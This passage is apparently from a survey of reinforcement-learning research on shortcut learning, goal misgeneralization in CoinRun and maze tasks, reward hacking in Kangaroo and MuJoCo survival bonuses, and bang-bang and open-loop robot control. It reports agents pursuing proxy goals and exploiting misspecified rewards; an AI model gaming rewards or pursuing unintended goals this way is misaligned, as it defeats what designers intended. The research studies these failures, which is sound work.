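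They also scored more game points than the agents without it, 4,050 against 2,777, so the punching agents had not found the highest-scoring policy in the training time they had. Blüml and colleagues gave their PPO network ten times as much training, and it reached 13,525 points. The same network scored zero in a version without monkeys or falling coconuts, even though the path to the joey was safe and both the joey and the fruit still earned points. Human volunteers' scores rose from 460 to 2,431 in that version.

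Pong's reward for winning points is sound, because a player that follows the ball can earn as much as one that follows the opponent's paddle. The problem is that the ball and that paddle always move together in the environment, and the score collapses when they are separated. In Kangaroo the problem is the reward, because an agent could see everything correctly and still score highest by punching monkeys. Its score would stay high, and the problem would show up only in a separate measure, such as how often it completes the level. Deleting an object from the input would not help, because punching monkeys would still earn the most points.

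However, a repair can work without showing which fault was present. Delfosse and colleagues also tried giving Pong agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and these agents did not learn to rely on the opponent either. The extra reward gave them a direct reason to follow the ball, even though the original reward had not been wrong.

Extra rewards can also introduce new faults. In Skiing, the researchers wanted agents to pass between pairs of flags and first rewarded them for their position relative to the flags. The agents learned to stop between a pair and stay there. Adding a reward for speed got them moving again. Their average score was then −6,530, up from about −23,000 without extra rewards and not far from the human score of −4,336.

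### Simplified games and human players

Blüml and colleagues wanted to know whether shortcuts like the one in Pong are common. Earlier studies had mostly made games harder, which can make a player fail even if it isn't relying on a shortcut, so the team looked for changes that people handle easily. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of at least 33 games. The study covered 32 variations of 17 games, and the players had trained only on the originals.

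To check that the changes were easy, the researchers recruited volunteers online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. The final data cover 128 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where it uses a new maze.

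The study measures each player's change in score relative to random play:

change = [(new score − random score in new game) − (old score − random score in old game)] ÷ |old score − random score in old game|

On this scale, −100 per cent means the player has fallen to the level of random play. In Pong, DQN drops by about 86 per cent and IMPALA by about 10 per cent.

Every algorithm's average score fell on the variations. IMPALA did best among the image networks and still averaged above the human expert level, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people had played. The relation-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues had the smallest overall drop, about 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Some changes helped the image networks. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood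 still.

It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest its training method as a likely reason, but they also argue that network design matters more than the algorithm. These claims are hard to judge because they describe PPO's network as the older, simpler one in the main text but as one in IMPALA's style in an appendix.

The human comparison has weaknesses too. Everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and no control group kept playing the original. The information page for Freeway also told players that the cars would be standing still. Practice could explain a small gain like the one in Pong, where the volunteers still lost heavily, but it is unlikely to explain the gain in River Raid, where the average score rose from 2,407 to 13,223.

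The study concludes that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, which fits Pong, where the trees had already identified the cue, but the drops in other games are more varied. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the player's own figure turned red. In Breakout, it fell from 391 to 4 when the ball and paddle turned red, but was 413 when only the bricks did. These results show that the networks can't cope with certain unfamiliar images, which is a serious weakness, but they don't show that the networks had been following the wrong object.

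In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. With the enemies removed, PPO scored nothing, while the volunteers' average score rose from 2,626 to 12,192. But *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the software, reports that PPO could not learn the enemy-free game even when trained on it from the start. The agent had probably never learned to rescue divers, so it had no way to score without enemies.

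### Strong players with weak models of the game

Some agents learn both a policy and a world model of the game, which predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. The policy can practise inside this model. One might expect an agent that plays Pong well this way to model the ball well. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested five such agents in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They froze each agent's finished world model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and then had the new policy play the real game.

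| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents were strong, and none of the new policies was. When the researchers let an independent Pong player act inside the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason, paddles disappeared, and one model failed to respond properly to the player's actions. The results come from one training run per agent, but the gap also appeared elsewhere. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of them, depending on the agent. (The researchers left DIAMOND out of this comparison because of its computing cost.)

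A likely explanation is that the original agents alternate between playing the real game, updating the model and improving the policy, so the model only has to be roughly right about situations close to the current style of play, and new data keep correcting it. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER was affected less, but Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no consistent pattern, so the explanation is at best partial.

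The experiment examined the agents' models, not their policies, so it doesn't establish whether the policies follow the opponent's paddle. It does show that a winning score is poor evidence that an agent has learned how the ball behaves. The ball is also easy for a model to ignore because it covers only a few pixels and adds little to the total prediction error. When the researchers added a penalty for errors in the area around the ball, policies trained in the frozen models improved by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs, but the best still averaged only −1.

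## A platform-game agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin

In Pong, a player can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the two move together. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent can similarly head for the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin, because the coin is always there. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes the game, which tests whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. Software generates each level at random, placing fixed and moving obstacles between the player, who starts on the left, and the coin. Hitting an obstacle ends the level. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, so a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right earn the same reward.

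### Finding out what the network detects

In 2020, interpretability researchers examined a network that had learned to play CoinRun and failed only about one level in 200. The network takes one small image at a time as input and has no memory. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a value function, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for delay. Training uses the value estimate to measure whether an action turned out better than expected, but the finished network does not use it to choose actions.

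The researchers traced the value estimate back to objects in the image in three steps:

1. They chose a layer in the middle of the network with 32 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers showing where some visual pattern occurs. A technique called integrated gradients divides the value estimate among these numbers.
2. They repeated this for a few thousand images. Non-negative matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table by a few recurring patterns, then reduced the 32 channels to a handful of features.
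3. They named each feature after the image patches that activated it most strongly.

If A(x) is the layer's activity for image x, and F is the part of the network that turns this activity into a value estimate, the attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The entries add up to the value estimate minus the value that F gives when the layer is silent, so the method accounts for the whole difference. It works for action probabilities too, but the researchers concentrated on the value function.

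They found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and characters moving right, among others. Coins usually raised the value estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it.

An attribution is only a claim about what the network uses, so the researchers tested two of the features by editing the network. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes the part of the signal along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

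| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit made the intended hazard about 30 times as deadly and had little effect on the others. Failures from enemies moving right probably increased because enemies can turn round. The last row shows that the buzzsaw edit was incomplete, since it caused only about 39 per cent as many extra failures as invisible buzzsaws did. The network must have another way of detecting buzzsaws.

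The researchers also found that interpretable features depended on varied training levels. Networks trained on only 100 levels completed 62 to 64 per cent of new levels, compared with 99 per cent for networks trained on 100,000, and their features were much harder to interpret. One feature seemed to encode a memorized count of the steps remaining in each level. The researchers tentatively suggested that interpretable features emerge for whatever varies across the training levels. CoinRun varied the layout of platforms and hazards but always put the coin at the end of the level.

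### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested them on new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Sometimes they collected the coin by running into it on the way.

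This failure is now known as goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. For Koch and colleagues, an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, even if the network doesn't represent the goal anywhere.

The success rate is hard to interpret because an agent can collect the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a blind rule that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50 per cent. Avoiding hazards could easily account for the difference. The trained agent missed the coin in 41 per cent of levels, but that figure overstates how often it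 ran past the coin, because it died or got stuck in some of those levels.

Hiding the coin, a form of input ablation, gives clearer evidence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained on ordinary levels earned nearly the same reward at test time whether or not the coin was visible, which implies that they collected coins mostly by chance. These agents had memory and used a different training algorithm, so the failure does not depend on the details of one set-up.

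Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels. Agents ran past the coin to the end less often as that share rose, and at 2 per cent they did so roughly a third as often as at zero. At 2 per cent, the extra incentive to seek the coin was small. If an agent that runs right still hits a moved coin about 59 per cent of the time, seeking the coin gains it 0.02 × 0.41, or less than one extra success per hundred training levels.

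Small changes in the coin's position during training can be enough for an agent to learn to find it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it.

The networks' value estimates were tied to reaching the end wall, while the policy simply moved right. Koch and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there, but the agent carried on through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

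### What the feature study could have predicted

The 2020 network fails in the same way. When the coin is elsewhere in the level, the network runs to the end unless it happens to hit the coin. It therefore had a coin feature even though its policy did not seek coins.

A careful reader of the feature study could have suspected that the agent was not seeking the coin. The researchers pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which makes it hard to assign credit between them. If the value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can credit the coin and the wall with one point each, or the coin with three and the wall with minus one, and produce about the same estimate. The researchers also noted that coins never appeared in the left half of the image. In one case, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent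 because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

The study could not have settled which goal the policy followed, partly because it mostly explained the value function, which does not choose the actions. Its two edits removed hazards, which a policy has to avoid whether it is heading for the coin or the end. Every image also came from a level with the coin at the end. The same attribution tools generally give the coin no positive credit when it lies elsewhere, so even the coin's effect on the value estimate seems to depend on its surroundings.

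Removing the coin feature and replaying ordinary levels would have done little to distinguish seeking the coin from running right, either. The view scrolls with the player, so a policy that seeks the coin also has to run right until the coin appears, which leaves only a few steps where the two rules differ. In a counterfactual test with the coin placed away from the end of the level, the two rules lead the agent to different places.

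### The maze and the cheese

Koch and colleagues found the same failure in a maze where the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a related network trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so the cheese did strongly influence its route. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The cheese attracted it more strongly at shorter distances.

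In this network, detecting the cheese did influence where the agent went. Of 128 channels in a middle layer, 11 tracked the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity of those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the replacement came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a place the researchers chose. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent more effectively, so these channels cannot be the network's only means of tracking it.

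An object feature can thus have a large effect or almost none on where an agent goes. This network may have used its cheese detector because the cheese appeared in a wider range of positions during training, as the coins did when they were spread over the last fifth of the level. Mini and colleagues did not isolate the effect of that wider range.

### Reading or predicting the goal before the test

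A decision-tree policy can reveal the problem earlier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains such trees directly with reinforcement learning. In one small grid world, the goal and a patch of lava stayed in the same places throughout training. The tree solved that layout, but its rules showed that it had not learned to find the goal in general. The agent got stuck in tests where the goal and lava had been moved, which confirmed this. However, getting stuck is a loss of skill, and it looks more like a memorized route than competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

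Another approach is to predict the goal from the training history. Koch and colleagues gave an early example of why this is difficult. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For the 108 agents that had trained without distracting objects, they first checked whether the choices were consistent enough for each object to have a score s, with

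P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The scores were based on watching each agent choose, so this accuracy does not measure how well the choices could be predicted from training alone.

Brown and Young built a model that gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training on a goal changes those values. It has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two, and the full model beat all the alternatives they tried. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-star result, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. The experiments used one network design and one run per training history, so it is unclear how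 well the model would apply to a game like CoinRun.

### The right reward in the wrong levels

CoinRun's reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The incentive was still misspecified, because the coin was at the end of the training levels and an agent could get the full reward by running there. The coin's position gave it almost no useful additional information. *Goal Misgeneralization* makes the same distinction when it calls the feedback in such cases underspecified rather than incorrect.

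A tester who moves the coin can detect the fault using the original reward, as in Pong but not in Kangaroo. The test therefore requires new levels but no new measure of success.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that generalizes the argument. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment, but pursuing the second would score badly on the first in some other environment. If training guarantees only a capable agent that is optimal in the training environments, it may produce one that pursues the second goal, since that agent would make no mistakes in training. The lemma establishes that this can happen but gives no probability. Koch and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent learned to run right because that is such a simple pattern of actions.

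### Making rare levels count

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked why a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough. If scores run from 0 to 1 and such levels make up a share α of training, an agent that fails all of them but plays perfectly elsewhere has an average score at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place whenever α ≤ ε.

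Their remedy is to train against regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so a method that looks for high-regret levels will keep returning to those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average score on any mixture of the possible levels.

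The training software keeps a stock of levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and replays those with the highest regret. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest method, which also edits levels and calculated the best possible score exactly, succeeded in all three test environments at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

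Exact best scores are rarely available outside such small worlds, and estimates can be wrong. In a task where agents collect keys to open chests, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score from past play. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so the method underestimated the best score there. Regret-based training also cannot replay a kind of level that never occurs, so when there were no separating levels, it worked only if the edits could create them.

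Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without any reward in the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, collected images from 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels, up from 59.13. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42 per cent.

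## Simulated robots with two-valued motor commands and gaits without sensors

The game-playing agents chose from a short list of buttons, but a robot's motor usually accepts any value within a range, often scaled from −1 (full power in one direction) to 1 (full power in the other). Designers let the policy use the whole range so that it can make fine adjustments. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* that policies trained on simulated robots often use the two ends of the range anyway, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. Other researchers removed the sensors from robot policies and found that several standard simulated robots could still walk.

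### Why the best command is often an extreme one

Seyde and colleagues explain the extreme commands with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible. Take a robot with one motor, whose state s changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here a is the motor command, f(s) is what would happen with the motor off, and g(s) is the effect of one unit of command. The aim is to maximize the total of r(s) − c(a) over time, where r(s) is the reward for being in state s and c(a) is a penalty for using the motor.

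A theorem called Pontryagin's maximum principle turns this into a small problem at each moment. The best command is the one that maximizes

k·a − c(a), where k = pᵀg(s)

The vector p, known as the costate, measures how much a small nudge to each part of the state would add to future reward. So k is the future reward that one unit of command buys at that moment. Suppose it is 0.6:

- With no charge, the quantity to maximize is 0.6a, a straight line that is highest at the end of the range, a = 1.
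- With a charge of |a|, every unit of command buys 0.6 and costs 1, so the best command is a = 0.
- With a charge of a², the slope of 0.6a − a² is 0.6 − 2a, which reaches zero at a = 0.3. That command is worth 0.09, while full power would be worth −0.4.

More generally, with no penalty, the best command is 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. A penalty of |a| changes the best command to 0 ("off") when k is between −1 and 1. Of the three cases, only the squared penalty generally makes commands between these settings optimal. The argument does not determine the command if k stays at exactly zero for a while. The theorem also assumes continuous time, whereas simulators move in small steps, though Seyde and colleagues found their steps short enough for the approximation to hold.

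A two-valued policy still needs the state to determine the sign of k. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, used a simulated cart that has to come to rest near a target as fast as possible. The best policy applies full thrust one way, then switches once to full thrust the other way. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous commands, took 31.6 steps on average, close to the 30.3 of a well-tuned two-valued controller. Shamass then changed the training to push commands towards the limits. The new policies used at least 90 per cent of full thrust in 99 per cent of steps, but they reached the target from only 2 per cent of starts because they did not switch at the right time. The ordinary SAC policies used that much thrust in only 32 per cent of steps, so a policy can come close to a two-valued optimum without being two-valued.

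Two settings per motor can also allow a very large number of commands. A simulated dog in one standard set of tasks has 38 motors, which gives 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, possible combinations at every step.

### Policies with only two settings

A policy for continuous commands usually outputs a bell curve for each motor and draws the command from it. Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a random choice between the two extreme commands, so the policy set only the probability of each. They made this change in the algorithms PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2. The first three read the robot's state directly, while DreamerV2 works from images and trains in a learned world model. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots, and ranged from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk.

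The two-valued policies generally did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. One exception was a pole task that penalizes large commands. The two-valued policy swung the pole up and kept it there, but it used full power the whole time and was penalized for it. SAC also did worse with two-valued commands on the pole tasks, where it tended to settle on a policy too early. The two-valued version of DreamerV2 did badly at spinning an object with a finger, a task the original version also had trouble with.

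These scores show that most of the tasks don't require intermediate commands. To find out whether the original policies used them, the researchers recorded 1,000 steps by MPO policies that could use the full range. In the finger, two-legged walker and four-legged walker tasks, the commands clustered at the limits. In the pole task with a penalty, the policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and near-zero commands to balance it.

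Coin tosses also change how a robot explores during training, and better exploration could have made up for a cruder final policy. Seyde and colleagues checked this with a distillation test. They trained two students, one with a bell curve and one with coin tosses, to imitate a bell-curve teacher. The students acted in the environment themselves, and the teacher supplied the command to imitate in each situation, converted to an extreme for the coin-toss student. The coin-toss student did about as well as the other on every task except Humanoid, so the conversion had little effect on the score in those tasks. This result alone does not prove that the teacher's commands were extreme, but the recordings support that conclusion. Humanoid's reward includes a penalty on commands, and the amount of two-valued behaviour there varied between joints and between training runs.

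The two kinds of policy were also about equally robust to changes in mass and friction and to delayed or noisy sensors. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robot's body smooths out the jumps in the motor commands, since a heavy limb cannot follow every switch. On real hardware, constant switching wastes energy and wears out the motors. If the designers want a policy for a real robot, a reward that leaves out energy use and wear is misspecified, even though two-valued control may be the best way to maximize the reward as written.

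### Charging for large commands

The obvious fix is to penalize large commands and abrupt changes. On the four-legged robot, these penalties made the commands smaller and smoother, but they also lowered the score on the original reward, and the resulting gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances.

A charge can even prevent a policy from learning the task. Seyde and colleagues made versions of three tasks that gave no reward until the robot performed fairly well, and then subtracted a squared charge:

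new reward = reward − 0.5 × (average of a² over the motors)

Early in training, moving brought a penalty but no reward. Policies with the full range of motor commands learned to minimize the penalty and ended with scores near zero. The two-valued policies could not reduce it, because both of their settings carried the same penalty, so they kept moving and eventually found the reward.

Designers who want smooth motion therefore have to balance the action penalty against the need to explore. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, begin training with coarse commands and gradually add finer ones. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) adds finer commands only where the learned value estimates suggest they would help.

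### Extreme commands that the reward does not explain

The training algorithm can also push commands to their limits. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated body with 80 leg muscles to walk. About 89 per cent of the muscle commands lay within 5 per cent of a limit. Making the muscles respond without delay, or switch on and off at the same speed, changed almost nothing, although the researchers had first suspected these features of the muscle model.

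They then examined the entropy bonus, an extra reward that PPO often gives for random commands so that the policy keeps exploring. The policy draws a number u from an unlimited bell curve with centre μ, and in their main experiment a smooth function, tanh, squeezes it into the motor's range. If the bonus measures randomness before the squeeze, it always favours a wider curve and has no direct effect on the centre. If it measures randomness after the squeeze, commands that pile up at a limit reduce the bonus. This bonus, H(a), changes with the centre at the rate

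∂H(a)/∂μ = −2 E[tanh u]

which pulls the centre back towards the middle of the range. The walking reward, which includes no charge for effort, was the same in all three conditions:

| Randomness bonus | Muscle commands near a limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Measured before the squeeze | 71% | 13,829 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 |
| Measured after the squeeze | 19% | 15,539 |

The policies with the most extreme commands scored lowest, so the reward cannot explain those commands. He and colleagues found the same order of extremeness with a simulated dog, at 46, 24 and 5 per cent. In a humanoid maze task in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 0.7 per cent of commands were near a limit with one training method and 92.3 per cent with another.

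The number of extreme commands also depends on where designers put the limits. Raffin (2025) found in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* that a popular simulation of a four-legged robot accepted commands from −100 to 100. After training with PPO, more than 99.9 per cent of the policy's commands lay between −5 and 5. None of those would count as extreme, but with limits of −1 and 1, every command above 1 or below −1 would have been set to the nearest limit.

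### Walking with a linear rule

Other studies have asked how simple the rule from sensor readings to commands can be. The usual test is a set of locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a robot earns reward mainly for moving forward. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural network with a single table of weights, M:

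a = Mx

Here x is the list of sensor readings, usually rescaled so that each has a similar spread. Each command is a weighted sum of the readings. To train the table of weights, the algorithm runs the robot once with a small random change added to the weights and once with the same change subtracted. It repeats this for many random changes and moves the weights towards the versions that got more reward.

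Linear rules learned all six tasks, and on the humanoid they reached average rewards above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. Neural networks did clearly better on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC scored about 11,500, compared with 5,024 for the linear rule after the same amount of simulated experience. Although simple, the linear rules use the sensors at every step.

Training the linear rules also revealed a problem with the reward. The humanoid earns five points for every step without a fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points, nearly twice the 2,500 that an earlier study had set as its threshold for success. Mania and colleagues found that these survival bonuses led their algorithm to policies that stood still, so they left the bonuses out of training. Across 100 training runs, the humanoid also learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards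 and move in a swirl. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) criticizes policies of this kind for exploiting unrealistic behaviour such as very rapid leg movements.

### Walking to a preset rhythm

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensor readings from the policy. Each joint follows an oscillator:

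qᵢ(t) = Aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + Bᵢ

The target angle of joint i at time t is qᵢ(t). Aᵢ sets the size of the swing, Bᵢ its centre, and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster or more slowly than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. The formula does not depend on the robot's state, so a computer can calculate every target before the robot moves. A search algorithm tries batches of settings and uses only the total score of each run to improve them.

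The five tasks were Ant (a four-legged robot), HalfCheetah, Hopper (a single leg), Swimmer (a chain with two joints) and Walker2d (a pair of legs). For Swimmer, a short demonstration program needs just two tuned numbers, the frequency at which both joints swing (0.62 times a second) and the lag of one behind the other (a twentieth of a cycle).

The researchers compared the oscillators with linear rules, PPO, SAC and an older network-based algorithm called DDPG. Each method trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

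| Task | Oscillators | Linear rule | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat PPO on three tasks but lost to SAC on four. (PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including their margins of error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.) Scores in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d include a bonus for not falling over, so a robot can earn a moderate score while moving forward slowly.

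On average, the oscillators had 7 times fewer adjustable numbers than the linear rules, 800 times fewer than PPO's networks and 27,000 times fewer than SAC's. The comparison is slightly biased toward the oscillators, because the researchers knew that walking is rhythmic and built that into the formula, whereas a network has to learn it.

Even the oscillators do not do without sensors altogether. They produce target angles, and a standard component called a PD controller turns these into motor torques:

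torque = K(target angle − actual angle) − D × (joint speed)

The controller reads the joints at every step. Raffin and colleagues treat it as part of the robot, since real motors often come with one. They note that the torques looked periodic, so more oscillators might be able to replace the controller, but they did not test this.

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by learning a list of motor commands, one for each time step. During training, their algorithm uses observations of the robot to estimate how a small change in each command would affect the states that follow. It then works backwards from the end of the run to calculate the costate, which also appears in the argument for two-valued control, and adjusts each command in the direction that raises the total reward. The finished list uses no observations,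 yet over runs of 100 steps it performed about as well as SAC on Ant and HalfCheetah, even with random variation in the starting position. Those runs are a tenth of the usual length, but the researchers report that the method also works over longer ones.

A fixed list of motor commands should work when disturbances are small and the robot's motion is not very sensitive to them. It generally cannot balance a pole upright, follow a path in noisy conditions or play Go.

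These results show that moderately good walking in the standard tasks needs little feedback, but not that feedback is useless there. Even with three times the training, the oscillators reached only 4,003 on HalfCheetah and 2,130 on Ant, less than half of SAC's scores. That gap doesn't measure exactly how much the sensors contribute, because a sine wave is only one kind of open-loop policy and a better one might score higher.

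As in the deterministic Atari games, you can't tell from an open-loop solution whether a trained network reacts to what it observes. One way to check is to record a trained policy's commands and replay them blindly in a new run, as Eberhard and colleagues did with SAC. Since the commands are the same, any change in score must come from the new starting position, which the original policy could have adapted to.

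### A sensor that the task does not need

Raffin and colleagues tested the networks' reliance on their sensors more directly by interfering with the first sensor in the list of readings. They added random noise to it, fixed it at zero, or fixed it at five, an unusually large value. SAC's performance fell quickly. PPO and the linear rules also got worse, but less so, and the oscillators, which never read the sensor, were unaffected.

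The researchers then trained SAC agents with noise on that sensor from the start. These agents learned to ignore the sensor and performed well despite the noise. Good performance therefore doesn't require the sensor, even though the ordinary SAC agents reacted strongly to it.

The experiment covered only one sensor, so the others may well matter. In a test with about 50 random pushes per run, the oscillators lost performance because they had no feedback and could not react.

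### From the simulator to a real robot

The last test used a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and its limbs. SAC and the oscillators were both trained in simulation to cover as much ground as possible in five seconds. In the simulator, SAC's policy was faster, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55 for the oscillators. The real robot walked at only 0.04 metres per second with SAC's policy, about 5 per cent of the simulated speed. With the oscillators it reached 0.36, or 65 per cent of their simulated speed, which was the fastest walk on record for that machine.

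The main cause seems to be jerky commands. The simulation left out the motors' dynamics and the reward counted only distance, so SAC could switch commands faster than real motors can follow, which can damage them. The oscillators' targets are smooth by design. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated robot during training or adding rewards for smoothness. The result is therefore better evidence of a fault in the simulator and the reward than of an advantage in walking without sensors.

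On another real robot, sensors clearly helped. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) reports that a learned policy with feedback moved a soft four-legged robot 41 per cent faster on flat ground than an open-loop baseline gait. Some of that gain could come from a better basic gait, but in tests of the sensors' contribution, feedback itself added 17 per cent on flat ground and 56 per cent on a slope.

Engineers can also combine a rhythm with feedback. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (Jia, Roche and How, 2026) describes a controller in which one network generates a repeating pattern for each joint and another uses the sensors to adjust the pattern's speed, size and timing within fixed limits. With this controller, a real Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, carried up to 5.9 kilograms, though training had covered only about 1.7 kilograms of extra weight.

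They also examined the activity of a network that produced joint targets without a built-in pattern. Its strongest rhythms were near the frequency of the robot's footsteps and twice that frequency. These rhythms could come from an oscillator the network had learned, but they could also come from the clock signal it received as input. A walking robot's sensor readings also repeat with every stride, so a policy that only reacted to its sensors could show the same rhythms.

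## Driving planners that barely use their cameras

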